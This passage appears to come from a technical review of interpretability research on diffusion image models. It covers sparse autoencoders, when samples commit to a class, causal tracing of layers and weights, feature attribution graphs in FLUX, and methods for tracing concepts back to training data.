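The SAE receives the first activation followed by the five residuals, [a_0, r_1, …, r_5]. Suppose a signal appears in the activations at the third recorded step with strength 1, then shrinks to 90% of its previous strength at each later step, as the regression predicts. It appears as (0, 0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73) in the raw activations, but as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) in the residuals. An SAE trained on residuals therefore needs a feature with only one nonzero step to represent the signal, instead of the four needed with raw activations.

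To see a feature's full course, one runs the regression forwards again. If u_i is the feature's vector for the residual at step i, its vector in the activations is

φ_i = W_i · φ_{i−1} + u_i

The table compares this SAE with one trained on the raw activations from all six steps. Both have 3,840 features, of which about 50 are active at each image position.

| Measure | Trained on residuals | Trained on raw activations |
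| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained variance of the residuals | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Explained variance of the raw activations | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Switch time found by a classifier (chance 0.25) | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Switch time found from five features (chance 0.25) | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The residual SAE describes step-to-step changes better than the raw SAE but describes the activations themselves worse. It does worse on the activations partly because all six steps are rebuilt from the features alone, so an error at one step carries into all the later ones. When both methods were given the true activation from the previous step, the residual SAE explained 0.76 of the variance and the raw SAE 0.72. The regression without any features explained 0.67.

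The lower half of the table comes from a test in which the time of the change was known. For 290 pairs of prompts from RIEBench, Yeung and colleagues switched from one prompt to the other at one of four steps. They compared the features in the edited region with those from a run that kept the first prompt, and trained a linear classifier to predict when the switch happened. They also looked for the switch without a classifier, by taking the five features that changed most and checking at which step their vectors entered. This located 60% of switches, while the raw SAE assigned nearly all of them to the first transition. The 60% figure calls for some caution, because the analysis they had specified in advance, which chose and weighted the features differently, located only 36%.

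The switch can be found without an SAE, as a classifier trained directly on the difference in activations was right 51% of the time. A classifier using separate SAEs for each step was right 63% of the time. The residual SAE has the advantage of connecting the change to particular features that can be followed across steps. The residual SAE also worked on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from class labels. In 62% of cases, a classifier using five features correctly identified which of three steps the label had changed at, compared with 54% for an SAE similar to TIDE.

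The test shows when a change enters the activations, but not whether it is visible in the finished image. A late switch may alter several features and leave the picture almost the same. The five features also did not show what kind of edit had been made. To find out when a concept is settled, a researcher would have to combine these features with steering or prompt switching.

### Why samples commit within a narrow window

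The success curves often fall steeply, and a simple model shows why. Suppose the training images form two equally large groups, dogs and cats. Along the line joining the centres of the groups, both groups have Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1, with means of 10 for dogs and −10 for cats. Mixing in noise multiplies the means by √ᾱ_t, the weight given to the original image, and leaves the standard deviations at 1. When √ᾱ_t is 0.01, the means are ±0.1 and the groups overlap almost completely. When it is 0.3, the means are ±3 and the groups hardly overlap.

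Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, measure commitment by copying a half-finished sample and completing both copies with different fresh noise. If the sample is at position y on the line, it becomes a dog with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−20 · √ᾱ_t · y))

and the two copies end up in the same group with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaging over y gives these values for the example, with t taken from Ho and colleagues' schedule:

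| t | Weight of the image | Chance that both copies are the same animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 954 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 769 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 674 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 563 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| 486 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Most of the commitment happens in about a fifth of the schedule, although the noise decreases smoothly throughout.

For real images, Biroli and colleagues predict that a sample commits to one of two main classes when

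Λ · e^(−2t) = 1

Here e^(−t) is the weight of the image, and Λ is the variance of the training images along their first principal component. Commitment occurs at a weight of about 1/√Λ, which is 0.10 in the example, where Λ is 101. For models trained on five image collections with two classes each, the measured curves had similar shapes and nearly lined up once time was divided by the predicted commitment time. For pandas and seashores, going from 16×16 to 32×32 pixels increased Λ from 3.05 to 12.11 and lowered the predicted weight from 0.57 to 0.29, which means earlier commitment.

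Differences that affect many pixels should therefore settle before those that affect few. This fits the finding that weather and style must be added to the prompt earlier than accessories, though the theory is about random continuations of models without prompts.

In *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) describe commitment as a loss of stability. If the data consist of two points, −1 and 1, the midpoint attracts samples until the image's weight reaches √(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.64. After that it repels them, and small fluctuations around that moment determine which point a sample moves toward. Earlier fluctuations die out, so skipping the first part of generation should do little harm. Raya and Ambrogioni tested this on models of digits, faces and small photographs by starting from pure noise at later and later times. FID stayed about the same or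 improved up to a certain starting time, then quickly worsened.

This may be compatible with the layout being readable at the first step. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the outcome is already determined at the start and might be predictable. If it adds fresh noise at each step, an early prediction should be less reliable. In the copying experiment, "fixed" means unchanged by fresh noise; changing the prompt or the activations is a different test.

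Some details can also settle before the class does. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, added varying amounts of noise to ImageNet photographs and then had a model remove it. They compared the results with the originals using the layers of an image classifier. Similarity in the output layer, which represents the class, dropped sharply around the middle of the noise schedule, while similarity in the first layers declined gradually. Some details remained after the class changed. In one case, a dog became a jaguar that kept the dog's paws and ears. This contradicts Ho and colleagues' observation that only large-scale features survive heavy noise. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) places the class transition at 0.6 to 0.7 of the schedule using CLIP vectors, so the time isn't constant.

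Li and Chen (2024) proved in *Critical windows* that such windows exist when the data are a mixture of many groups. Suppose the groups are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and all the cat groups lie within a distance of 10 of one another and at least 1,000 from everything else. If we ignore smaller terms, the window for "cat" runs from ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 in the same time units, as the image's weight falls from 0.1 to 0.001. If you add an amount of noise within this window to an image of a brown cat and then remove it, you get a random cat. With less noise the cat tends to stay brown, and with more it may become a dog.

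If the groups are nested, with breeds inside species, generation makes one choice after another in a series of such windows. The proof assumes a perfectly trained model and continuous time. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) later dropped the assumptions about the shape of the groups and extended the theory to language models. A trained model shows signs of the same nesting. In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) searched for the peaks of the noisy image distribution and saw peaks for individual images merge into peaks for whole classes as the noise increased.

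### Is style settled early or in the middle?

The steering and prompt-switching results seem to conflict. Tinaz and colleagues could change style only in the middle stage, while Sammani and colleagues found that style is among the first things that have to enter the prompt. The experiments differ in several ways:

| | Tinaz and colleagues | Sammani and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Five newer models |
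| Intervention | One feature in the middle block | The whole prompt |
| Duration | One stage | From the switch to the end |
| Success | CLIP similarity rises at all | A vision-language model recognises the style |

The most important difference is how long each intervention lasts. When a prompt changes at τ = 0.9, the new prompt also guides the middle and final stages. Early insertion therefore shows that waiting longer makes the result less complete, but not that the early steps alone produce the style. An early feature edit, by contrast, stops at t = 0.6, and the remaining steps follow a prompt that never mentions the style.

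The feature edit is also a weaker test in the early stage, so its failure there is poor evidence that style can't be changed then. Tinaz and colleagues chose their style features by looking at images from the middle step, then picked the features with the most similar word vectors from the SAEs for the other steps. Those vectors come from lists of objects, so the early match for "cartoon" may not represent a cartoon style. They also edited only the middle block, where Kwon and colleagues had found that changes rarely affected overall style.

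The studies also measure success differently. A slightly flatter, more cartoon-like picture raises the CLIP score, but a vision-language model may still not classify it as a cartoon, so a style edit in the middle stage could pass the first test and fail the second. The reported times are also closer than the labels "early" and "middle" suggest. In SDXL, new styles for a bowl of fruit worked until about τ = 0.5, which is already inside the range that Tinaz and colleagues call the middle stage, and new styles for a kitchen interior worked even later.

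The most likely explanation is that a complete change of style has to begin while the layout is still forming, because a sketch or a painting often arranges a scene differently from a photograph. The surface appearance can still change for a while after the layout is fixed. Yamamoto and colleagues' oracle became better at reading materials and colours between steps 6 and 13, but that doesn't show when the model settled them. A direct test would compare the style prompt with the style feature over the same limited range of steps, using the same model and judge. If a style prompt used only from τ = 1 to 0.6 produced cartoons and the feature didn't, the early failure would be due to the feature rather than the timing.

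## Tracing the components and pathways that produce a concept

Switching prompts can show when "dog" has to enter the prompt, but it doesn't show which parts of the network turn the word into an image of a dog. The coarsest way to find out is to change one layer at a time and see whether the dog appears or disappears. Finer methods score individual weights or follow a concept from one feature to the next.

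### Repairing a damaged run

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, brought causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion. The method damages part of the prompt and then looks for layers that can repair the image:

1. Generate an image from a prompt such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and record the activations of every layer.
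2. Add Gaussian noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh" and generate again. The style should disappear.
3. Repeat the damaged run, but copy one layer's activations from the first run at every denoising step.
4. Measure the CLIP similarity between the new image and the original prompt. If it exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using human ratings, the layer counts as causal for style.
5. Do the same for every other layer.

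The causal layers for objects, styles, colours and actions were spread across the U-Net, with more in the upsampling half. Restoring the first self-attention layer's activations could recover a style but not an object, a colour or an action. Restoring self-attention and convolutional layers often recovered the concept, while restoring cross-attention layers mostly did not, although the prompt enters through them. One possible reason is that an image layer's activations also contain whatever the clean run has already drawn. Restoring some layers could repair the image even when noise covered the whole prompt, so a successful repair doesn't show that the layer added the concept.

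The text encoder had only one causal location, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the damaged phrase. A quick edit to that layer's output matrix removed styles and objects, but the same edit to the other 11 self-attention layers did not. The test that located this layer favors early layers, because every later layer can respond to the repair.

The result for the text encoder did not extend to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found a single causal location in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 but none in those of SDXL or DeepFloyd, which use other text encoders. They therefore developed LocoGen, which gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a different prompt. For example, most layers receive "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh" and two receive "a bicycle in the style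 of painting". If the image loses the Van Gogh style, those two layers control that style.

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at layer 8 controlled style, and two starting at layer 6 controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 cross-attention layers, small groups starting at layers 45 and 15 controlled style and objects, respectively. In DeepFloyd, the location varied even among concepts of the same type. Layers starting at layer 6 controlled the face of the British monarch, and layers starting at layer 12 controlled that of the US president.

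Causal tracing and LocoGen seem to disagree about cross-attention, but they test different things. Suppose that layers A and B can both supply a style:

| How the layers combine | Restore only A in a damaged run | Remove only A from a normal run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either layer is enough | Style returns | Style stays |
| Both layers are needed | Style stays absent | Style disappears |

If either of two layers, A and B, can produce a concept on its own, removing A alone would wrongly suggest that A plays no part, because B acts as a backup. If both layers are needed, restoring A alone would give the same wrong impression. The two tests complement each other, and removing several layers together can reveal backups that single removals miss. Finding a causal layer doesn't determine which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues showed that edits to non-causal layers can change stored facts in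 language models.

### Weights that work for or against a concept

A layer of the U-Net can have millions of weights with different roles. Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, estimate what would happen if each weight were zero. Their method, CAD (component attribution for diffusion models), starts from a number J that measures how strongly the model expresses a concept. To erase parachutes, J is the squared difference between the noise predictions for "parachute" and for an empty prompt. The score of weight w_i is

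score_i = w_i · ∂J/∂w_i

The score, w_i times its gradient, is a first-order estimate of how much J would fall if w_i became zero. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.1, so it supports the concept. A weight of −0.4 with a gradient of 0.3 scores −0.12, so removing it should strengthen the concept. One backward pass gives the scores of all the weights. Yamamoto and colleagues similarly used gradients to rank components with their oracle. An earlier method fitted a regression to random removals and needed 100,000 of them to explain one prediction by an image classifier.

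Nguyen and colleagues removed small random sets of weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 a thousand times, and the estimated changes in J correlated well with the real ones. Random sets are probably an easier test than the highest-scoring weights, which the method later removes. Backup pathways can also make the estimate wrong. For example, if J = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) and the weights a and b both equal 1, both gradients are zero, so both weights score zero. Removing either one leaves J at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

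To erase an object, Nguyen and colleagues set the roughly 0.1% of weights with the highest scores to zero. Across ten kinds of object, a classifier recognised the target in an average of 78% of images before the edit and 2% afterwards. Recognition of the other nine fell from 78% to 71%, so the removed weights were not entirely specific to the target. Erasing Rembrandt's style also affected Caravaggio's. Adversarial prompts built with access to the edited model's weights brought back churches in 40–48% of attempts and nudity in 68–69%. Nguyen and colleagues cite resistance to attacks as support for their hypothesis that a few weights store each concept, but the attacks' high success rates suggest that much of the concept remained.

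More surprisingly, they found that some weights work against a concept. To test this, they set J to the negative training loss on five photographs of the object and removed the weights with the most negative scores. The share of recognisable cassette players rose from 7.2% to 27.6%, and that of chain saws from 69.0% to 98.2%. Recognition of other objects fell by at most about four points. They used the same classifier to select the five photographs and evaluate the results, so some of the gain may come from making objects look more like the classifier's training images. It is also unclear whether these weights suppress the object directly or support something that competes with it.

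### Layers where stereotypes form

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRFLOW*, used layer swapping in FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to study why prompts that mention only an occupation produce people of a stereotypical gender or race. For each pair of prompts, they ran the model on both with the same random seed and replaced one layer's output in the first run with its output in the second. The score is 1 − LPIPS between the resulting image and the second prompt's image, so a high score means that swapping this one layer can move the image most of the way toward the second prompt's image.

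A few layers accounted for most of the effect. Chen and colleagues interpret the early ones as setting up the image's structure, the middle ones as drawing stereotypical concepts from the text, and the late ones as spreading those concepts across the image through self-attention. If so, balancing the text encoder's output may not be enough, because the layers that generate the image reinforce the stereotype. Their debiasing method, FairFlow, adds learned directions only at these layers and only during part of generation. It made the people in the images more diverse in both models. But LPIPS measures any visual difference, so a layer could also score highly by changing the pose or background.

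### Splitting a feature's input into contributions

*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces connections between sparse features in FLUX.1-schnell to find what one layer passes to another, which can't be learned just from knowing that both layers matter. The model has 19 blocks with separate weights for text and images, followed by 38 single-stream blocks that process the two together. The tracing covers the first 16 blocks.

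The main obstacle is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is the nonlinear part of a block and processes each token separately. An SAE can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but not how features on one side produce those on the other. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, with encoder and decoder vectors like those of an SAE. Mazur and colleagues trained 32 transcoders, one for text and one for image in each block, with 49,152 features each. Like TIDE, the transcoders receive the denoising step as an extra input. Without this input, the text transcoder in layer 6 had about twice the error.

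To explain why one feature is active at one position and step, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model once and record its activations.
2. Fix all attention weights at their recorded values, so that attention only computes weighted sums.
3. Fix the number by which each normalisation layer divides, which makes normalisation linear too.
4. Replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the recorded error, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed.
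5. Run one backward pass from the target feature to find how much each earlier feature contributes to it.

Every block adds its output to a running vector at each token, so a contribution can travel directly from an early block to a late one. The contribution of a source feature is

A = z · (g ⊙ m)ᵀ d

Here z is the source's activation and d is its decoder vector. The vector m contains the multipliers that FLUX applies to the MLP's output, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The score h is the target's value before negative values are set to zero, and the vector g is the gradient of h with respect to the running vector just after the source's block. All the contributions add up to h minus a constant b.

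In an invented example, a feature for red regions in an image of "a white stop sign" has g = (2, 1) and m = (0.5, 1) for every source, so g ⊙ m = (1, 1).

| Source | z | d | Contribution to "red" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text feature "stop sign" | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.6 |
| Text feature "white" | 3 | (−1, 0) | −3.0 |
| Transcoder error | | | 0.7 |
| Prompt and noise embeddings | | | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 3.8 |

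If b = −1.3, then h = 2.5 and the red feature is active, although the prompt specifies white. Without the "stop sign" feature, h would be −3.1 and the red feature would be off.

A second backward pass, from "stop sign", extends the graph. Suppose that an earlier "road sign" feature contributes 4 to "stop sign" and the embeddings contribute 1, so "road sign" accounts for 0.8 of the input to "stop sign". "Stop sign" accounts for 5.6 of the 9.8 units of input to "red", measured in absolute value, a share of 0.57. The strength of the path from "road sign" through "stop sign" to "red" is the product of these shares, 0.46. Mazur and colleagues use such path strengths to decide which features to expand next and which to drop.

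Computing a real graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 graphics card. Merging positions and dropping weak sources still leaves graphs with a median of 310 nodes if the target is an image feature and 493 if it is a text feature.

### What an exact sum can hide

Before any pruning, the contributions add up exactly no matter how poor the transcoder is, because the recorded error makes up the difference. If the transcoder in the example had no "stop sign" feature, the 5.6 would be counted as error. The only named source would then be "white", which suppresses red, and the graph would miss the real cause.

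Errors are large in practice. In the graphs for image features, named features accounted for 46% of h − b on average, error nodes for 30%, and the embeddings for 12%. The error share includes contributions from features that were not expanded before the search reached its time limit. In the graphs for text features, named features accounted for 84%. With all 32 transcoders in place and no error correction, the model still produced images with the right overall composition, but fine details changed.

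At the blocks that Mazur and colleagues tested, the transcoders matched or slightly outperformed SAEs with the same architecture in all six comparisons, as measured by the error at a given number of active features.

Because the calculation holds the attention weights fixed, the graph, like an attention heat map, shows where information moves but not why the model attends there. If "stop sign" acts mainly by directing attention to other tokens, the graph won't show that effect. The calculation also holds the set of active features fixed, but an intervention may change both that set and the attention weights.

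Mazur and colleagues removed features one at a time from the original model and measured the effect on other features in the graph. The median rank correlation between predicted influence and actual effect was 0.69 in graphs for image features and 0.56 for text features. The graphs are useful for choosing what to test, but their exact numbers are less reliable.

### Correcting a colour prior

FLUX.1-schnell often draws a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In the graph for red image regions, the positive contributions from text features for red objects on the words "stop sign" outweigh the negative contributions from features for "white". To test this, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the activation of the red feature by −80, alone or together with three of the text features for red objects, using 30 seeds for each of three prompts. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the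 requested colour in a minority of images, while suppressing all four features gave it in 26 to 30 of the 30 images per prompt. The text features apparently still make the sign red through other routes when only the red feature is suppressed, which makes this the study's clearest example of a backup pathway.

Suppressing four features might work better than suppressing one, regardless of which three are added. The researchers therefore ran a larger comparison, with eight prompts and 30 seeds per prompt, in which they kept the number at four and varied how they chose the other three.

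| Companions to the red feature | Requested colour (%) | Still red (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit at all | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| None | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

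The graph's advantage over co-activation in producing the right colour is not statistically significant, and co-activation takes much less compute. One annotator found that the graph's choices destroyed fewer objects, but the gap was only 2.5 points when a vision-language model labelled the same images. The graph's choices also destroyed the blue strawberry on all 30 seeds, perhaps because colour helps make a strawberry recognisable.

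A multiplier of −80, like SAeUron's negative multipliers, subtracts far more of each feature than was present, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how much these features contribute in an ordinary run.

### Binding colours and positions to objects

The graphs also show how FLUX links objects to their positions. For "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph of the red image feature contains text features for "left". If the two objects swap positions in the prompt, the graph contains text features for "right" instead. These text features are active on the whole phrase about the red object, including its position, so the text side seems to bind the position to the object before the image side uses it.

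Strengthening "right" with a multiplier of 10 and reversing "left" with a multiplier of −10 moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images, compared with 39% when only "left" was reversed. The usable range is narrow, since multipliers of 30 and −30 ruined 59 of 80 images.

The evidence about colours that leak to the wrong object is weaker. In "a red apple and a blue cup", a few red text features make small contributions to the blue image feature. Amplifying them across 16 similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of images and the surroundings red in 62.5%. Adding that much red from any source might have similar effects, and the experiment did not test red features from outside the graph for comparison.

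### Ten blind-labelled experiments

Mazur and colleagues found the case studies through an exploratory search. They looked at roughly 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that led to a testable hypothesis. They then tested ten predictions on sets of prompts, using annotators who didn't know which edit had produced each image. Three people labelled five of the experiments, with a pairwise Cohen's κ of 0.71–0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One person labelled the other five.

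| Experiment | Raters | Result | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat features suppressed early | 3 | Cat removed in 72.2% | Suppressed late: 0% |
| Baseball context suppressed | 3 | Bat keeps its shape but loses its identity in 87.5% | Bat features suppressed: 27.1% |
| Dog features and a cat suppressor reversed | 3 | Dog becomes a cat in 36.1% | Dog features alone: 2.8% |
| Baseball meaning of "bat" amplified 100 times | 3 | Baseball meaning in 70% | Amplified 30 times: 33% |
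| Position words changed | 3 | Red object moves right in 85% | "Left" alone: 39% |
| Earlier reflection feature suppressed | 1 | Reflecting surface intact in 86.4% of successful edits | Later feature: 37.5% |
| Colour prior corrected | 1 | Requested colour in 82.1% | Co-activation: 76.7% |
| Stray red features amplified | 1 | Blue object turns red in 25% | Surroundings turn red: 62.5% |
| "Seven" amplified when the prompt asks for five | 1 | 8.05 objects on average | No edit: 5.31 |
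| "Empty" amplified for "without a cat" | 1 | Cat absent in 12.5% | No edit: 8.75% |

The cat suppressor is a text feature active on "dog" that contributes negatively to cat features, so it resembles the weights that CAD found to work against a concept. Reversing it alone never produced a cat. The successful combination also used a weaker edit to the dog features than the comparison (−20 instead of −60), so the suppressor may not explain the whole difference.

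In the failed negation experiment, the text features for emptiness respond correctly to "without a cat", but amplifying them hardly affects the image. The image side makes little use of this information, even though it is readable on the text side.

A vision-language model also labelled all ten experiments, and its labels gave the same direction for every comparison. The largest difference was for the baseball bats, where the model found the intended result in 37.5% of images instead of 87.5% because it still classified many of the plain sticks as bats.

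### Other models and simpler tasks

Mazur and colleagues repeated two of their analyses on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. One measured the share of a graph's total contribution that comes from the image side as generation proceeds. This share rose from 10% to 95% over the four steps of FLUX.1-schnell, and from 22% to 94% at matching noise levels in FLUX.1-dev. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium it rose from 9% to 64%, so the text matters for longer in that model.

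The other was the colour comparison, judged only by the vision-language model. On FLUX.1-dev, features chosen from the graph gave the requested colour in 81.9% of images that were red before the edit, compared with 62.7% for features chosen by co-activation. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium the figures were 65.7% and 41.4%, but edits to the graph-chosen features destroyed a third of the objects. The graphs were also less complete on both models, and on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium they explain only the pass that uses the prompt. Nobody has yet repeated the position or leakage experiments on either model.

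A fuller account is possible when researchers know the correct computation in advance. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to add numbers modulo 23, with the letters A to W standing for 0 to 22. Given pictures of two letters, it draws the letter for their sum. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle, and its activations combine the two numbers in the products that appear in

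cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

Kim and colleagues could check each part of this computation against the formula. There is no such formula for a white stop sign in FLUX, so the evidence has to come from interventions.

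## Tracing concepts to the training data

A model's concepts come from its training images and captions. To trace them, researchers estimate which images shaped a concept, train small models on artificial images to watch concepts develop, and compare a model's output with real images to find concepts that it produces too rarely or too often.

### Estimating the influence of one image

The most direct way to measure a training image's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for each of 100,000 images would take 100,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the effect from gradients instead. The influence function for training image i is

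I(i) = g_Vᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_i

V is a number that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the model's error on a generated picture. The vector g_V contains the derivatives of V with respect to the model's weights, and g_i contains those of the training loss on image i. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the whole training set. H⁻¹ · g_i approximates how the weights would shift if image i counted for less in training, and multiplying that shift by g_V estimates the resulting change in V.

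Suppose a model has two weights, with g_V = (2, 1), and H is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1. An image with gradient (2, 0) has an influence of 2 · 2/4 = 1, and an image with gradient (0, 1.5) has an influence of 1 · 1.5/1 = 1.5. H accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. Without it, the scores would be 4 and 1.5, which reverses the order.

The formula assumes that removing an image changes the weights only slightly. For networks with hundreds of millions of weights, a method called TRAK also compresses the gradients by random projection, which adds more error. TRAK and its successors for diffusion models, D-TRAK and DAS, measure a training image's influence on the whole generated image. For a pencil drawing of Pikachu, TRAK tends to retrieve other pencil drawings, which are little help in finding the images from which the model learned Pikachu.

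### A loss for one concept

Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, define a training image's contribution to a concept c as its effect on the probability that c appears:

p_θ(c) = E[ p(c | x_0) ]

Averaging over all the images the model generates gives global attribution, while using a single generated image x_0 gives local attribution for the particular Pikachu in that image.

To estimate this effect, they replace V with a loss that compares two prompts:

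L_concept = E[ ‖ sg[ ε_θ(x_t, c) + λ · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, c₋)) ] − ε_θ(x_t, c) ‖² ]

Here c is the full prompt, "pencil drawing of Pikachu", and c₋ is "pencil drawing". As in Concept Sliders, the difference between the two predictions should mostly represent Pikachu. The operator sg treats the expression in brackets as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient therefore points to the weight changes that would push the prediction further towards Pikachu. A training image scores highly if training on it would change the weights in a similar way.

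Park and colleagues also changed the training loss so that its gradient moves the model's running estimate of the clean image towards the training image. They added noise to training images deterministically, by running DDIM backwards, and rescaled the gradient from each denoising step to length 1.

Their simplest test used 10,000 pictures of red and blue triangles and circles, with no red triangles among them. The trained model could still draw red triangles. For each generated picture, the researchers checked what share of the ten highest-ranked training images had the same shape or colour.

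| Method | Shape, seen combinations | Colour, seen combinations | Shape, red triangles | Colour, red triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| DAS | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| D-TRAK | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| TRAK | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

For a blue circle, any similar training image has both the right shape and the right colour, so DAS and D-TRAK do well without separating the two. For a red triangle, they retrieved only blue triangles. A test on face photographs that left out smiling men with glasses gave a similar result. On the missing combination, Concept-TRAK averaged 0.97 and DAS 0.67, although DAS scored slightly higher on combinations in the training set (0.96 against 0.92).

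Concept-TRAK's advantage is largest for single images. When the researchers averaged gradients over 256 generated faces per concept, Concept-TRAK, DAS and D-TRAK all scored 1.00. With prompts such as "cat in the style of graffiti art", averaging raised DAS's precision for the style from 0.047 to 0.925, but it still found no images with the right object. Concept-TRAK scored 0.95 for the style and 1.00 for the object. It had trouble distinguishing similar animals in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For single images, its precision was 0.925 for cats but only 0.188 for jaguars, for which it sometimes retrieved tigers.

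### Finding a concept or finding its cause

These scores measure whether the retrieved images contain the concept, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model learned the concept from them. An ordinary image search for triangles could score 1.00 without access to the model.

The benchmark Attribution by Customization is meant to provide generated images whose sources are known. Park and colleagues used example pictures to teach Stable Diffusion 1.4 new tokens, generated images with those tokens, and searched for the examples among 100,000 images from LAION, a collection scraped from the web. On 48 test images, TRAK's recall in the top ten was 0.04. Adding the concept loss raised it to 0.26, then the new training loss raised it to 0.34, deterministic noising to 0.56 and rescaling to 0.955. When the steps are added in this order, those that make gradients steadier account for more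 of the gain than the concept loss does. But the researchers kept the model's weights fixed, so the examples shaped only the new tokens. The benchmark therefore can't test whether the influence formula correctly estimates changes to the weights.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, ran a stricter test on whole-image methods. For each method and test picture, they removed the 2% of training images the method ranked highest, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same noise. They compared the resulting changes with those caused by removing the same number of random images. An AUC of 0.5 means that the two removals had indistinguishable effects.

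| How the images were chosen | Paintings (ArtBench-10) | Captioned photographs (COCO) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity in DINO's activations | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| TID, Liu and colleagues' method | 0.889 | 0.783 |

Gradients clearly add information on the paintings, but on COCO, DAS did no better than choosing visually similar images. Park and colleagues did not test Concept-TRAK by retraining models. They argue that such tests don't suit concepts, because if half the photographs show glasses, removing the most influential ones still leaves plenty. A rarer concept would avoid this problem, though retraining a text-to-image model many times takes a lot of computation.

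Computing time also limits the search. Concept-TRAK needs 32 GPU-hours to prepare 100,000 images and three minutes for each query. At that rate, preparing the 2.3 billion images with English captions in LAION-5B would take about 736,000 GPU-hours. The images that Stable Diffusion learned about Pikachu from may therefore lie outside the small set that Park and colleagues searched. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) cut the time for a whole-image query to a few seconds by training an image embedding to approximate a slower attribution method.

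A newer method compares activations instead of gradients. In *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run the model on the same noisy image with and without the target concept in the condition, and record how the difference in activations changes over the denoising steps. They then look for training images whose differences change in much the same way. In a similar test with held-out red triangles, 92% of the method's top ten images had the right shape and 94% the right colour. D-TRAK found the colour but missed the shape, the reverse of its result in Park and colleagues' test, so the property that dominates a whole-image ranking depends on the setup. On paintings in five styles, the new method's top-ranked image had the right style in 90% of cases but, with a separate query for the object, the right object in only 30%. The main results include no scores for Concept-TRAK.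 Similar activations also don't show that removing an image would change the output.

Even a reliable influence score would leave legal questions open. Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to payment.

### The order in which a model learns concepts

Nobody knows every concept in every image of a web-scraped dataset, so for *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues made 5,000 images, each showing one circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. Three digits replaced the written prompt. They trained a diffusion model on large red circles and the three classes that differ from them in one property. To draw the other four classes, the model had to combine properties in new ways.

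The researchers generated 50 images of each class after every pass through the data (an epoch) and used classifiers to check the three properties.

| Epoch, approximately | What the model could draw |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | Rough shapes and sizes |
| 10 | Still mostly red objects, red being the commonest training colour |
| 20 | Blue objects in unseen classes one change away from a training class |
| 40 | Small blue triangles, two changes away from any training class |

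The ability to draw small blue triangles appeared suddenly, partly because of how Okawa and colleagues scored it. They multiplied the probabilities that the shape, colour and size were right. If a model learns each of n abilities with probability p per time step, the chance that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

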